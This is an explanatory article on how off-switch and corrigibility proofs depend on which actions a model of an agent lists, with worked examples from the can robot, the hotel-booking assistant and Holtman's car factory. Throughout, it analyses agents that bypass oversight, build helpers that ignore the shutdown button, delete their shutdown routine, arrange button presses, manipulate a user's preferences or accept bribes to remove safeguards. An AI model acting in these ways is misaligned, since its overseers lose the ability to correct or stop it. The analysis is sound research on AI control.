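# Safety guarantees that depend on which actions the model of an agent includes

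## What does a safety guarantee assume about an agent's actions?

In AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, a safety guarantee is a mathematical proof that an agent will behave safely under stated conditions. Many of the best-known proofs concern switching the agent off. An agent can usually achieve more of its goal by staying on, so it may have a reason to stop people from turning it off. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) called a system "corrigible" if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it. They looked for a goal that would make an agent corrigible, but found only partial answers. Other researchers have since proved that, under certain assumptions, certain agents will accept being switched off.

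These safety guarantees are proofs about models, and each model includes a short list of actions the agent can take. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives its robot three: act at once, propose the action and wait for a human's decision, or switch itself off. The paper leaves "adding more options" to future work. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) starts from the same three. Pessimistic results also use short lists. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) examines a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, according to which many agents will resist shutdown. The agent in that theorem can press a shutdown button, leave it alone, or prevent it from being pressed. A real system can do more than three things, and how that affects a proof depends on which actions are missing and on the type of proof.

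### A robot with three actions

The terms used here come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. The agent is whatever makes the decisions, and its environment is everything it cannot change at will. At each step, the agent observes the state of the environment and picks one action from its action set, written A(s) because the available actions can depend on the state s. The environment then returns a numerical reward and a new state. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. If the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, the process is called a Markov decision process, or MDP.

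*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, describes a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. Its battery charge is either high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or return to its base to recharge. It earns one point for each can. Searching is safe on a high charge, but on a low charge the battery may go flat. Somebody then has to rescue the robot, and it loses three points.

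The agent's goal is the largest expected sum of rewards. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey by Kevin Murphy, describes this as an instance of the maximum expected utility principle: weight the worth of each possible result by its probability, add these up, and take the action with the highest total. Suppose that searching brings in three cans an hour and waiting brings in one, and that a low battery lasts through an hour's search 60% of the time. Counting only the next hour, the robot's options at low charge are worth:

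- search: 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × (−3) = 0.6
- wait: 1
- recharge: 0

So the robot waits. (Over two hours, recharging and then searching would win with 3 points, against 2.4 for searching straight away. Either way the robot avoids the risk of a flat battery.)

The modeller decides which actions to include before any calculation starts. For example, Sutton and Barto leave "recharge" out of a robot's actions when its charge is high, because recharging then "would always be foolish". The omission is harmless here, but it is still a judgement about which options matter. In one exercise, they ask what a driver's actions are. These could be muscle twitches, movements of the pedals and wheel, torques at the tyres, or choices of where to drive. Sutton and Barto call such modelling choices "at present more art than science".

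### Three lists that can differ

A safety proof covers the actions in the model's action set. A system's real options are all the actions it can take, whether or not anyone has listed them. Its recognised options are the actions it represents and compares when it chooses. A standard MDP treats these three sets as one, and many of the problems with safety guarantees arise when they differ.

The model may lack an unmodelled option, which is a real option missing from the action set. Soares and colleagues describe a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell used a genetic algorithm, a kind of search that mutates and selects designs, to evolve an oscillator. One solution used the tracks on a circuit board as a radio, which picked up oscillating signals from nearby computers. Receiving radio signals was an unmodelled option that the hardware had all along.

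An agent may also be unaware of some actions it can perform. *MDPs with Unawareness* (Halpern, Rong and Saxena, 2010) extends the MDP to cover this case by giving each state a set of actions the agent can perform and a subset it is aware of. In the paper's example, a first-time player of a video game thinks the game responds only to the arrow keys, when it also responds to eye movements in front of the webcam.

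An agent may also recognise options that its designer does not. Halpern and his co-authors point out that most humanoid robots have more than 20 degrees of freedom. Designers can program a few basic actions by hand, such as walking on a level surface, but to cross uneven rocks the robot will almost certainly have to explore and find new ones. Earlier proofs will not have taken these new actions into account.

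A model can also include an action that the system cannot perform. For example, the can robot's model still includes "recharge" when a cleaner has unplugged the charging base. This matters most when the unavailable action is the safe one, such as asking a human for permission when nobody is there to answer.

An agent chooses among the actions it knows about, so it cannot choose one it has never thought of. That protection may not last, because the agent may discover the action later. Halpern and colleagues give their agent a special "explore" action that can reveal new actions, and they show that how well and how quickly it can learn depends on the probability of discovery. If that probability is too low, the agent may never learn to play nearly optimally. If it is somewhat higher, the agent can learn to do so, but may need exponential time. If it is high enough, polynomial time is sufficient.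 A safety guarantee that holds only because the agent has overlooked an action therefore lasts only until the agent discovers it, and how long that takes depends largely on the probability of discovery.

### Guarantees from incentives and from incapacity

The calculation for the can-collecting robot is a very small example of an incentive guarantee, which is a proof that a safe action is the best of the listed actions by the agent's own standard. Searching is listed and could drain the battery, but the robot doesn't search because waiting is worth more by that standard.

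If "search" is removed from the list of actions at low charge, no sequence of the remaining actions ends in a flat battery. From a high charge, searching leaves the charge high or makes it low, and waiting changes nothing. From a low charge, waiting changes nothing and recharging brings the charge back to high. This is an incapacity guarantee, a proof that no listed action can lead to the harmful outcome. It doesn't depend on the rewards, so it would still hold if each can were worth a thousand points. The incentive guarantee would fail, because searching at low charge would then be worth nearly 1,800 points and waiting only 1,000.

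An incapacity guarantee fails as soon as the model's list of actions gains one with any chance of leading to the harm, even if the agent has no reason to choose it. An incentive guarantee can tolerate any number of harmful actions on the list, provided that the agent scores them all below the safe action. It fails if a harmful action scores higher, and if the two tie, the proof does not determine which one the agent will take. Incentives work through the options that an agent recognises, but an incapacity guarantee has to cover every action the agent can actually take, because the agent can flatten its battery by accident, or while exploring, with an action whose effects it does not understand.

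Soares and colleagues thought it unwise to build a system that "wants to resist its creators but cannot", because an agent smarter than its makers might get around limitations that had looked very solid to them. This is a good argument about unlisted actions, but it does not show that incentive guarantees avoid the problem. In their formal model, the agent picks its actions from two finite sets, and "best" means best within those sets.

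### Removing and adding options

If an action is the best in some set, it is also the best in every smaller set that contains it. The proof takes one line. Let *a* be the best action in a set A, so that no action in A has a higher expected utility. Every action in a smaller set B is also in A, so no action in B has a higher expected utility either. Economists know this as property alpha and associate it with Amartya Sen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in its entry on preferences, writes it as

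B ∩ C(A) ⊆ C(B) whenever B ⊆ A,

where C(A) stands for the options chosen from A. Remove "search" from the can robot's list, or "recharge", and waiting stays on top.

Taking options away from an agent preserves an incentive guarantee only if the safe option remains. If "wait", the safe option here, is removed, the robot has to choose between searching, valued at 0.6, and recharging, valued at 0. It will search for the next hour, with a 40% chance of a flat battery.

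Property alpha has no counterpart for larger sets, so the best action in a set may not remain best when others are added. The proof that waiting is best compares it only with searching and recharging, so a fourth action could rank anywhere, including above waiting. The table adds other actions, one at a time, to those available to the robot at low charge.

| Added action | Expected points | Best action now | Chance that the best action flattens the battery | Other harm from the best action |
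|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash a light to attract help | 0.2 | Wait | None | None |
| Pick up cans on the way to the base | 1.5 | The new one | None | None |
| Search at double speed | 1.8 | The new one | 40% | None |
| Unplug a fridge, charge from its socket and pick up cans within reach | 2 | The new one | None | The food spoils |

The double-speed search is worth 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 3 = 1.8 because it finds five cans if the battery lasts. The textbook robot could unplug the fridge without new hardware, since it already has an arm and a gripper.

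Extending an incentive guarantee to a longer list of actions requires checking each new action. *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability* (2009), by Felix Brandt and Paul Harrenstein, restates Sen's result that an agent's choices fit a single preference relation exactly when they satisfy two conditions, alpha and gamma. Under gamma, an option chosen from each of two sets is also chosen when the sets are merged. So if waiting beats each new action in a separate comparison, it is the best in the combined list. These comparisons can't include an action that nobody has thought of.

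Thornley's theorem, as Thorstad sets it out, assumes Menu-Independence, which means that an agent that ranks X at least as high as Y on one menu of options does so on every menu that has both. Waiting therefore still ranks above searching when the fridge option is added, but the assumption doesn't guarantee that waiting remains the top choice. Thornley's alarming conclusion, that an agent which prefers to stay on will reliably prevent the pressing of its button, depends on the list of acts as much as a reassuring one would. It would fail if the agent ranked a fourth act above prevention, and that act might be harmless.

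Some philosophers and economists doubt even property alpha. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a polite dinner guest named Erna declines the last apple in the basket when the alternative is nothing, but would take it if there were also an orange. Another guest would stay at a friend's house for tea but goes home when the friend offers a choice of tea or cocaine, because the guest has learned something about the host from the longer menu. A common reply is that alpha was meant to apply only when a change of menu leaves the agent's information unchanged. The encyclopedia's *Notes to Preferences* doubts that anyone can identify such changes without relying on a criterion of the same sort as alpha.

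An agent that gives each action a fixed value and picks the highest will satisfy property alpha. But the values can change when an action is removed. If "ask the manager" disappears from the can robot's list, the robot may infer that the manager has gone home and that no one will bring it any cans. Waiting might then be worth 0.1 instead of 1, which would make searching the better option even though "wait" is still on the list.

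### Two ways to damage a guarantee

Suppose the office relies on the theorem that, at low charge, the robot's best action carries no risk of a flat battery. The theorem is true with the three original actions.

The guarantee becomes false if the agent can also search at double speed, because the best action then has a 40% chance of draining the battery. Redoing the calculation with the new action included shows this.

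The fridge does a different kind of damage. With that option added, the theorem is still true, since a robot plugged into the wall will not run flat. But the food is spoiling. A flat battery was the only harm that the three original actions could cause, so ruling it out was as good as proving the robot safe. That last step, from "no flat battery" to "safe", was never part of the proof. It rested on the list. Checking the proof again will turn up no mistake, which makes this damage easier to miss, and the repair is to widen the definition of harm. (Picking up cans on the way to the base does neither kind of damage. It makes "waiting is best" false, and the office is better off for it.)

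Nayebi's theorem shows how the second kind could arise with an off switch. Under the theorem, the best policy for an AI assistant is always to wait for the human "whenever that action is available". If the assistant had an extra option that put the human out of reach, taking it would make waiting unavailable, and this part of the theorem would still be true but would require nothing of the assistant. Nayebi anticipates some of this by including a separate term in the assistant's utility that penalises any change in how well the off switch is predicted to work, and another that penalises false statements, so that the assistant gains nothing by lying to the person at the switch. But an assistant that makes only true statements gets full marks on the truthfulness term, even if it chooses which true things to mention and which to leave out.

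## Does the off-switch theorem survive when the robot has more options?

The off-switch game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues has two players, a robot and a human, and a single decision. The robot is considering an action that could help or harm the human. She knows how much the action is worth to her, but the robot doesn't. Call that worth U, and count the outcome in which nothing happens as 0. The robot moves first, with the three options listed in the table. If it proposes the action and waits, the human either lets it go ahead or presses its off switch. The robot's goal is to maximise the human's utility, so the two players share the same payoffs:

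| Robot's move | Human presses the switch | Human lets the robot go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | U | U |
| Propose the action and wait | 0 | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

A robot that acts at once has bypassed the switch, so pressing it makes no difference.

The theorem assumes a rational human, who lets the robot go ahead if U is zero or more and presses the switch otherwise. Under that assumption, waiting is never worse than the robot's other two moves. If the robot also thinks U could be either positive or negative, waiting is strictly better than both moves.

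Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, illustrates the theorem with an example from Stuart Russell, one of the four inventors of the game. Rob, an AI assistant, can book an expensive hotel for Alice. It doesn't know how much she would like the hotel, and treats every value between −40 and 60 as equally likely. Its three moves are worth:

- book at once: 10, the midpoint of the range
- do nothing: 0
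- propose the hotel and wait: 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18

The last figure comes from a 60% chance that Alice says yes, in which case the hotel is worth 30 to her on average. If she says no, nothing happens.

Waiting wins because Alice's answer lets the good bookings through and stops the bad ones. Compared with doing nothing, Rob gains the good bookings, which contribute 18. Compared with booking at once, it avoids the bad ones, which would cost 0.4 × 20 = 8. Its advantage over the better of the two alternatives is the smaller of these numbers:

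Δ = min{P(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0], P(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0]} = min{18, 8} = 8.

Neither number can be negative, which proves the first part of the theorem. Both are positive whenever U could turn out either positive or negative, which proves the second part.

The argument works only if Alice's answer depends on U and Rob is unsure what the hotel is worth. If Alice tossed a coin, waiting would be worth 5, half the value of booking, so Rob would do better to book. If Rob were certain that the hotel was worth 10, asking would be as good as booking if Alice were rational, and worse if she might make a mistake. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) ran 1,000 simulations in which a robot learned a human's tastes from 30 noisy choices. The robot never deferred when it kept only a single best estimate of those tastes, but versions that tracked their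 uncertainty sometimes did.

### Finding out without asking

In the three-move game, Rob can learn what Alice wants only from her answer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this an important limitation. They write that a robot with another source of information might disable its off switch, learn what it needs, and then decide for itself.

Suppose Rob can read Alice's diary, which shows exactly how much she would like the hotel. Rob can then book it if the value is positive and do nothing otherwise, without giving her a say. This is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18, the same as asking her. With this option included, asking Alice is still never worse than the alternatives, but it is no longer strictly better than all of them, so the theorem gives Rob no reason to ask her rather than read her diary.

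Small costs can break the tie. Benavoli and colleagues add a cost of communication to the game, and find that an uncertain robot with a rational human should defer only if the benefit covers that cost. If Rob's question annoys Alice by one point, asking is worth 17. In the three-move game that hardly matters, because booking at once is worth only 10. Once the diary is available, one point is enough to make Rob stop asking. (A cost to reading the diary would tip the balance the other way.)

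### A second hotel

Now suppose that there is a second hotel, that Rob has the same uncertainty about it, and that Alice's liking for one hotel reveals nothing about her liking for the other. Rob could learn how much she would like each of them, and then book the better one or neither. There are three cases:

- She would like both (36%). The better hotel is worth 40 on average.
- She would like only one (48%). That hotel is worth 30 on average.
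- She would like neither (16%). Rob books nothing.

The total is 0.36 × 40 + 0.48 × 30 = 28.8. If proposing the first hotel is the only form of deference on Rob's list, deferring is still worth 18, so Rob will decide alone. Even the weak part of the theorem fails here, although Alice is perfectly rational and Rob wants only what is good for her.

This is because Rob can do more by itself than by asking. If Alice may choose between both hotels and neither, deferring is also worth 28.8 and the tie returns. Letting Rob propose the second hotel if she turns down the first partly fixes the problem. If she judges each offer on its own merits, this adds 0.4 × 18 and brings the value of deferring to 25.2.

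| What Rob does | Expected value to Alice |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| Books the first hotel | 10 |
| Proposes the first hotel | 18 |
| Learns about the first hotel, then decides alone | 18 |
| Proposes the first hotel, then the second if she says no | 25.2 |
| Learns about both hotels, then decides alone | 28.8 |
| Lets Alice choose between both hotels and neither | 28.8 |

The gap widens as the list of hotels grows. Learning about all the hotels and then choosing is worth 35.6 with three hotels and 50.9 with ten, while proposing one particular hotel is worth 18 either way.

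More generally, if Alice can choose from everything that Rob could do, and she knows what each option is worth to her, no extra option can beat deference. She would pick the best option, and Rob's choice can't be worth more to her than that, however Rob makes it. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes a game with this structure, in which the robot can defer or take one of three other actions, and the human chooses among the same three if the robot defers. The off-switch game is narrower because the human can only say yes or no. *The Oversight Game* (2025), which studies a robot that chooses between acting and asking over many steps, recovers the off-switch game as a special case in which oversight can only let an action stand or switch the robot off.

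### When Alice's answer may be wrong

So far Alice has always known her own mind and Rob has always understood her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues were aware that people are less reliable than this. An autonomous car driving a toddler to preschool, they point out, should not offer the child an off switch. They analysed a human who sometimes errs, but assumed that the robot's beliefs follow a bell curve and that errors are rarer when more is at stake. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, removed both assumptions. In their version, the value of deferring depends on five numbers: the chance that the action is good, its average worth if good and if bad, and the chance that the human decides correctly in each case. Written out,

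value of deferring = P(good) × P(yes | good) × E[U | good] + P(bad) × P(yes | bad) × E[U | bad].

Neth applies the same reasoning to a hotel that Rob is fairly sure about, with a value anywhere between −10 and 90. Booking it at once is worth 40. If Alice's answers are always right, asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, so there is little to gain from it. Now let *e* be the chance that her answer is misleading, whether because Rob mishears, because she is lying, or because she is deceiving herself. Deferring is then worth

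0.9 × (1 − *e*) × 45 + 0.1 × *e* × (−5) = 40.5 − 41*e*.

When *e* exceeds about 1.2%, this falls below 40 and Rob does better by booking without asking, even in the original three-move game.

How often Alice can be wrong before Rob does better by not deferring to her depends on how sure Rob is. For the earlier hotel, with values from −40 to 60, deferring is worth 18 − 26*e* if Alice is wrong with probability *e*. Booking at once is worth 10, so deferring is better until Alice is wrong about 31% of the time. An extra option removes most of that margin. Suppose Alice is wrong 10% of the time, and Rob can read her past hotel reviews, which would mislead it only 5% of the time. Asking her is worth 15.4, but reading the reviews and deciding alone is worth 16.7. With that option available, deferring is best only if Alice is at least as reliable as Rob's other sources.

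The effect of human error also depends on the kind of mistake. In Neth's case, mistaken refusals do nearly all the damage. Each percentage point of them lowers the value of deferring by 0.405, while each point of mistaken approvals lowers it by only 0.005. Neth's Alice is also as likely to misreport a hotel she would love as one she hardly cares about. Suppose instead that she errs mostly when little is at stake, as in the model of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. Let her chance of a wrong answer be 1/(1 + e^(|U|/5)), where e is now the base of natural logarithms. That chance is 27% when five points are at stake and under 2% when 20 are. She is then wrong about 6% of the time overall, five times Neth's threshold, yet deferring is still worth about 40.2 and is better than booking. So the 1.2% threshold does not apply to every kind of human error. It is most relevant to lies, misheard answers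 and other failures that are no rarer when the stakes are high.

### Learning is not the same as deferring

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their theorem to a well-known result about the value of information. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that, under certain conditions, an agent never expects to do worse by learning something before it chooses. If S is the set of available actions and E stands for each thing the agent might learn, then

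Σ P(E) × max over S of E[U | E] ≥ max over S of E[U].

The left side is the value of learning before choosing, and the right side is the value of choosing now. The inequality holds because an agent that has learned something can always ignore it and do what it would have done anyway.

Neth points out that the same set S appears on both sides. Learning changes what the agent believes but not its options. Deferring changes both. Rob gets Alice's answer, which can only help, but loses the option of booking the hotel after she says no. If Alice is perfectly reliable, this loss doesn't matter, because Rob would not want to book a hotel that she dislikes. If she may be wrong, losing the option can do more harm than her answer does good.

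If the error rate is 2% in the case where Rob is fairly sure, deferring is worth 39.68. If Rob could listen to Alice and then do as it liked, it would get 40, because it would book whatever she said. Even after a no, there is about a 16% chance that she would like the hotel, and the gain from a hotel she likes is so much larger than the loss from one she dislikes that booking is worth 2.8 on average. Rob satisfies every condition of Good's theorem and is willing to hear her opinion, but doesn't act on it.

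Once "listen, then decide" is added to the three-move game, deferring is therefore never strictly better than listening, whatever the error rate. Below the 1.2% threshold, Rob would obey a no anyway, so the two moves tie. Above it, Rob would overrule her, so listening is better.

Neth also questions whether an AI agent would satisfy the conditions of Good's theorem. An agent may prefer to avoid information that could mislead it if it gives special weight to bad outcomes or cannot put precise probabilities on events. The theorem also assumes that the agent is certain to update its beliefs correctly. Exact updating is computationally intractable in general, so a realistic agent has reason to doubt that it will always update correctly. These objections concern how the agent makes decisions, and they apply even if its list of actions is complete.

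Neth accepts that Rob is right to ignore Alice when she is probably mistaken, provided Rob's initial beliefs are sensible. But the off-switch game was attractive because designers find it very hard to write down what people want, and a robot that always deferred would not need them to get it right. If deference depends on the robot's initial beliefs about human preferences, designers have to get those beliefs right, which is presumably just as hard. Neth's example is a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. A robot that is confident enough in the plan, and slightly doubtful about people's answers, will carry it out without asking. This is a strong argument against calling deference guaranteed, but it does not show how often a robot would fail to defer. That depends on the robot's confidence and the kinds of mistakes people make.

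### When the robot knows something the human does not

Alice also knew everything relevant about the hotel. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) gives two cases where the human would lack relevant information: a robot that has physically inspected its workspace, and a software agent that has read a codebase. Either may have information about how a plan could fail that its supervisor does not have.

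Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, keep the robot's three moves but let each player see only part of the situation. In their main example, a human wants an assistant to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has code that works on only one of the versions, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth:

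| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human should say yes on version 2.0, where the code is worth 2 on average, and no on version 1.0, where it is worth −1. The average payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the assistant instead runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. The best plan therefore has the assistant run the code without asking half the time, even though both players are fully rational and want the same thing.

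Garber and colleagues prove that if the human knows everything relevant that the assistant knows, at least one best plan has the assistant defer every time. The same is true if the assistant can report everything it has seen. In the file example, it could say which version the code was for. The human would then approve only code that works, and the average payoff from always asking would rise to (3 + 5)/4 = 2.

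Adding communication is not a reliable remedy, because Garber and colleagues also show that a limited increase in what the assistant can say may make it defer less. In the example from the 2024 version of their proof, deferring less and always deferring are tied. The table below breaks the tie by raising one payoff from 1 to 1.5. The assistant sees which column applies and the human sees which row applies. All twelve combinations are equally likely, and each number is the payoff if the action goes ahead.

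| | A1 | A2 | A3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 5 | −10 | −1 |
| B2 | −10 | 5 | −1 |
| B3 | −10 | −10 | 1.5 |
| B4 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

If the assistant can't send any message, it should always defer. The human then approves only in row B4, and the total payoff over the twelve combinations is 30. If the assistant acted alone in column A3 and deferred in the other columns, the total would be 29.5.

Suppose the assistant can attach one of two messages to its proposal. The best plan is to defer in columns A1 and A2, using the messages to tell the human which column it is, and to act alone in A3. The total is 15 + 15 + 9.5 = 39.5. If the assistant always deferred, two of the columns would have to share a message, and the best total would be 39. With a third message, the assistant can identify every column, and always deferring is best, with a total of 41.5. As the number of available messages grows,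 the assistant therefore goes from deferring in all cases to deferring in two-thirds of them with two messages, and back to all of them with three.

Giving the human more information can also make the assistant ask her less often. In another version of the file example, the assistant always asks when the human can see only the first digit of her version number. When she can see the whole number, the best plan is for the assistant to ask only half the time, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3.

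In each of these examples, the human's payoff in the model is higher when the assistant defers less. Garber and colleagues reply that a payoff function may leave out some of what she cares about, so a plan that maximises it may not be the one she would want. They leave open whether situations like their examples are common in practice.

### Does "bypass oversight" already cover every extra option?

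One could defend the original theorem by arguing that it never left out an option. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues sort a robot's actions into three kinds: those that prevent the human, "by whatever means", from switching it off; those that allow her to; and those by which the robot switches itself off. On this reading, disabling the switch is only one way to bypass oversight. Reading Alice's diary and then booking alone is another, because the robot acts without her approval, so the theorem should cover it.

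The three kinds cover every action, but the payoff table doesn't cover every action's payoff. It gives every action that bypasses oversight the same payoff, U, which is the value of the particular action the robot would otherwise have proposed. The proof compares booking a hotel with proposing that same hotel, but it does not compare proposing one hotel with investigating two.

The defence works better if every action that bypasses Alice comes with a matching proposal. Let *b* be Rob's best way of acting without her. A rational Alice who knew what *b* was worth would veto it only if it were worse than doing nothing, so proposing *b* would be at least as good as doing it. For example, Rob could ask permission to find out what she thinks of both hotels and book the better one. She would agree, and the proposal would be worth 28.8, the same as acting without asking. The weak part of the theorem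 therefore holds however many options are added, as long as each comes with a free proposal that Alice can judge correctly. The strict part holds only if *b* might turn out worse than doing nothing. Investigating both hotels never turns out worse, so her veto adds nothing in this example.

Some actions have no such proposal, or lose value when the robot stops to ask. The last room may sell while Alice is thinking. A plan may have too many steps for her to follow, which is again the problem of an assistant that knows more than the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do not themselves treat the bypass category as covering everything. They leave extra options to later work and warn about a robot that disables its switch, learns and then decides, which is an action in that category.

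The categories also sort actions only by their effect on the off switch. Neth raises, but doesn't pursue, the worry that Rob might change Alice's preferences to make them easier to satisfy. Suppose Rob could talk her into valuing the hotel at 60 and then propose it. If Rob scores the outcome by the preferences she ends up with, this is worth more than anything in the earlier table. Rob has deferred, Alice's switch works, and the theorem is true, but the proof doesn't cover this harm, as with the can-collecting robot that unplugs the fridge.

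A designer might try to offset a longer list of options by making the robot less sure what a customer wants, since uncertainty gives it a reason to ask. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated this with a robot that receives a noisy signal of the customer's preferences. Making the robot distrust the signal more than it should strengthens its incentive to wait, but beyond a certain point it also makes the robot less useful, because a completely uncertain robot can't tell which action is worth proposing. When the robot had more actions to choose from, it had to give up more usefulness to have the same incentive to wait. They concluded that incentives to allow human oversight will probably be harder to create as an AI's decisions become more complex.

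## Do corrigibility proofs depend on their action sets too?

The robot in the off-switch game defers because it is unsure what the human wants, so it may stop deferring once it is sure enough. Soares and his co-authors tried to design a goal that would make an agent accept shutdown even if it had no doubts about that goal, and Koen Holtman and Nayebi later tried to complete this work. The agents they consider have more actions available than the off-switch robot, which has only three. They can build machines, write software and start other agents, any of which might keep running after the original agent has shut down.

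### Two actions and a button

In the model of Soares and colleagues, the agent acts twice. It picks a first action, a₁, from a finite set. Its programmers then press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent observes which. Finally, it picks a second action, a₂, from another finite set that includes shutting down. The programmers supply two utility functions. U_N describes the agent's normal work and may contain mistakes, while U_S rewards a safe shutdown. The problem is to combine them into a single utility function U that meets five requirements:

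1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent a press.
3. It has no incentive to cause a press.
4. It builds other agents only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, it pursues U_N.

An agent that uses U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if somebody does will usually prefer one case to the other. Suppose normal work is worth 10, shutting down is worth 4, and there is a 50% chance of a press. The agent expects 7, so it would give up one point of normal work to block the button and get 9 for certain. If shutting down were worth 20, the agent would want the button pressed, and it might do harm on purpose to provoke a press.

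Utility indifference, which Soares and colleagues adapted from an idea of Stuart Armstrong's, adds a correction f to the pressed case:

U = U_N if nobody presses the button, and U = U_S + f(a₁) if somebody does,

where f(a₁) = E[U_N | no press; a₁] − E[U_S | press; a₁].

In the example, f is 10 − 4 = 6. The agent now expects 10 whether or not anyone presses the button, and giving up a point to block the button would leave it with 9.

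Soares and colleagues prove two main things about this agent. After a press, it chooses the same second action as an agent that cares only about U_S, because f depends only on the first action, which is already in the past. Before a press, it ranks its first actions by v, the normal value it expects from each if nobody presses the button. If p is the probability of a press, a first action is worth

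(1 − p) × v + p × v = v,

so p drops out. The agent will not give up any normal value, however little, just to make a press more or less likely.

### A helper that ignores the button

Suppose the agent can work alone, which scores 10 whether or not anyone presses the button. Now suppose it can also build a helper that speeds up the work but does not respond to the button. With the helper, normal work scores 11. If the programmers press the button, the helper keeps working, and that outcome scores −5 under U_S.

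| First action | No press | Press, before correction | Correction | Press, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work alone | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Build the helper | 11 | −5 | 16 | 11 |

The agent is indifferent to the button in both rows, as the proof requires. It also builds the helper, because 11 is more than 10. If the runaway helper's value under U_S were −5 million, the correction would grow to 5,000,011 and the agent would still build the helper.

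The correction causes this, because without it the helper would be worth 11 − 16p, and the agent would work alone whenever the chance of a press was above 1/16, or about 6%. Soares and colleagues prove more generally that the agent takes any gain in normal value, however small, no matter how much this reduces its ability to shut down. They imagine an agent that writes the control software for heavy machinery on a building site. It would not use even a moment of computing time to make the machinery stop when someone presses the button.

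The helper undermines this guarantee just as the fridge undermined the can-collecting robot's. The theorem is still true, but it no longer implies that the agent is safe.

Adding a different action would make part of the theorem false. The model assumes that the agent chooses its second action by maximising U. Suppose the agent could first edit its own code, and that deleting the shutdown routine would free a little memory for normal work. Deleting the routine would raise its normal value, so it would do so, and a press would no longer shut it down. *Utility indifference*, an article in Arbital's online encyclopedia of AI alignment, describes this fault in an early proposal by Armstrong. The correction subtracts U_S, so any damage to shutdown increases the correction the agent receives.

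Soares and colleagues present the helper problem as a failure of their own construction. They trace it to a conflict between the fourth and fifth requirements, since an agent that acts exactly like a U_N maximiser until someone presses the button cannot also make sacrifices to keep its shutdown working. They do not know how large those sacrifices should be, but the agent should not preserve its shutdown "at all costs", because it might then use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

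### Pressing the button to avoid bad news

Soares and colleagues also describe an option that breaks the third requirement. A coin is about to land, and U_N is 10 if it comes up heads and 0 if tails. Watching the coin has an expected value of 5. The agent could instead build an arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so the expected U_N given no press is 10, and the agent builds the arm.

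The formula above is still correct. The agent gains nothing by changing the overall chance of a press, but it gains by arranging for presses to coincide with bad luck. An agent that could not reach its own button might commit to doing damage whenever things went badly, so that its programmers would press the button for it. Soares and colleagues suggest that a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might remove this incentive, but they leave the idea to later work.

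Arbital discusses a variant that gives the two utility functions fixed weights, such as 75% for normal work and 25% for shutdown, whatever the real chance of a press. This deals with the helper, which is now worth 0.75 × 11 + 0.25 × (−5) = 7, less than the 10 that working alone is still worth. But it does not deal with the arm, which doubles the normal part of the total from 3.75 to 7.5 and leaves the shutdown part unchanged. A designer who had included only the helper in the action set would have wrongly concluded that fixed weights solve the problem.

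### Putting new machinery inside the model

In 2019, Koen Holtman set out to close the gaps that Soares and his co-authors had left. His agent's action set contains every sequence of commands that it could send to any machine or subagent that might ever exist. Commands to machines that do not exist have no effect. When the agent builds a crane, its action set stays the same, but some of the commands in it start to work. This makes the list of actions complete, but the model of the world now has to predict correctly what every command would do, including commands to machines that nobody has invented yet.

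In Holtman's example, an agent runs a car factory. It earns two points for each petrol car and one for each electric car. After someone presses a button, it loses two points for each petrol car, so it should switch to electric ones. A correction like the one above stops the agent from lobbying people to delay the press. However, the corrected agent is indifferent to whether a second petrol-car line, run by a subagent, would respond to a stop signal.

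To fix this, Holtman adds a penalty of 10,000 points. It applies in any state where an agent switching to the post-button goal would expect to score below a set minimum (5 in his simulations). The normal value that the correction is meant to replace also includes the penalty, so the correction does not cancel it. In the helper example, −5 is below the minimum, so the agent would lose 10,000 points by building the helper and would work alone instead.

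Holtman proves that this agent behaves exactly like a normal agent with the added penalty before a press, and exactly like an agent with the post-button goal afterwards. The proof has three conditions:

- Nothing in the world forces the agent to change its reward function or makes it worthwhile to do so.
- Each reward function gives an outcome the same score, whichever reward function the agent is running.
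- The rest of the world reacts in the same way, whichever reward function the agent is running.

He also shows what can happen when the conditions fail. In one simulation, a character called the Bribal Cat offers the agent free petrol cars if it deletes its correction, and the agent accepts if the bribe is large enough.

Holtman found a stranger case when he could not finish the proof without the third condition. The agent can build a device that inspects its reward function and sabotages electric-car production if it finds the plain post-button function there. The device never triggers, because the agent is running the corrected version. But the threat of sabotage lowers the value that the correction subtracts, so the agent gains by building the device. Holtman designed another version of the agent to remove this loophole.

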